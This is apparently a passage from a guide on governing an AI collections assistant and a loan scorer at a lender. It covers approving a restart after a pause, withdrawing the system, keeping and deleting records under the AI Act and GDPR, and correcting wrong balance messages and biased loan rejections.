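Under the lender's authority table, the head of risk approves a restart after hearing from the head of collections, who wants the assistant back. So does the vendor, which earns nothing after the second day of a pause under the suspension clause. The vendor's assurance that the product is ready therefore deserves the same caution as one from the head of collections.

The approval should fit on a page and include the version, the test results, the cause of the fault or a note that nobody found one, and the number of errors that would stop the assistant again. Whoever investigates the next fault will need that page, particularly if the same fault comes back.

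The head of risk can also be too strict. No vendor can prove its model safe, so demanding that proof amounts to withdrawing the assistant without anyone having decided to. If the assistant has passed the agreed tests and the head of risk still refuses to let it return, they should state what evidence is missing and how the lender could get it.

### Taking the system out for good

The lender's chief executive has to decide within 30 days whether to withdraw the assistant. Good reasons to withdraw it would be a third pause for the same fault or a vendor that won't reveal which model it now uses. The lender might also find that templates and a few employees did the job well enough without it.

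When the lender withdraws the system, it first collects the records, because the vendor may delete them soon after the contract ends. The lender needs the complete message logs, the customers' replies, the test results, and the notes on who ordered each pause and why. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping a high-risk system's logs, but customers may complain or sue long after that, so the lender's lawyers will usually want to keep some records longer.

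Under the GDPR, however, a company may not keep personal data longer than it needs them, and a vendor that processes data for it must delete or return them when the service ends, whichever the company chooses. The lender should therefore copy the data and check that it can open the files without the vendor's software before ordering the deletion. It can put the old messages where only a few people can read them and set a date for destroying them.

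Copies are harder to trace because the vendor may have passed messages to the model developer, kept backups or used customers' replies to tune its product. Deleting a file doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. In the Rite Aid case, the regulator ordered the company to delete algorithms as well as images, but a buyer can't demand that from its vendor unless the contract provides for it. The buyer should at least ask the vendor for a written list of what it deleted, what it still holds and how long it will keep it.

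### Correcting what the system did

Turning the assistant off doesn't correct the wrong balances in messages it has already sent. In the earlier example of a slow halt, 725 of its 14,500 messages were wrong. A program can compare the balance in each message with the account on that day, but employees have to read the messages to find other kinds of errors. The lender should search back to the last day a check found nothing unusual, because the fault may have begun before anyone noticed it.

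Writing 725 corrections by hand takes one person about nine working days, or all 20 employees less than half a day. If they are still doing the assistant's work, they also have that day's urgent messages to answer. Customers who are losing money should come first, such as those who paid too much or incurred a charge because the message gave the wrong date. The lender has to send them a refund as well as an apology with the right balance, and it has to correct any missed payment it reported to a credit agency by mistake.

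The loan scorer is a harder case, because no account shows what the right answer would have been. In the earlier example, it rejected 45 of 100 applicants born abroad, when the lender would have expected about 20. The fault probably cost roughly 25 of them a loan, but the scores don't show which ones. The lender has to reconsider all 45, using people or another method that doesn't rely on the suspect scores. It should write to them without waiting for complaints, because most applicants never learn that a model was involved. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by the time the letter arrives.
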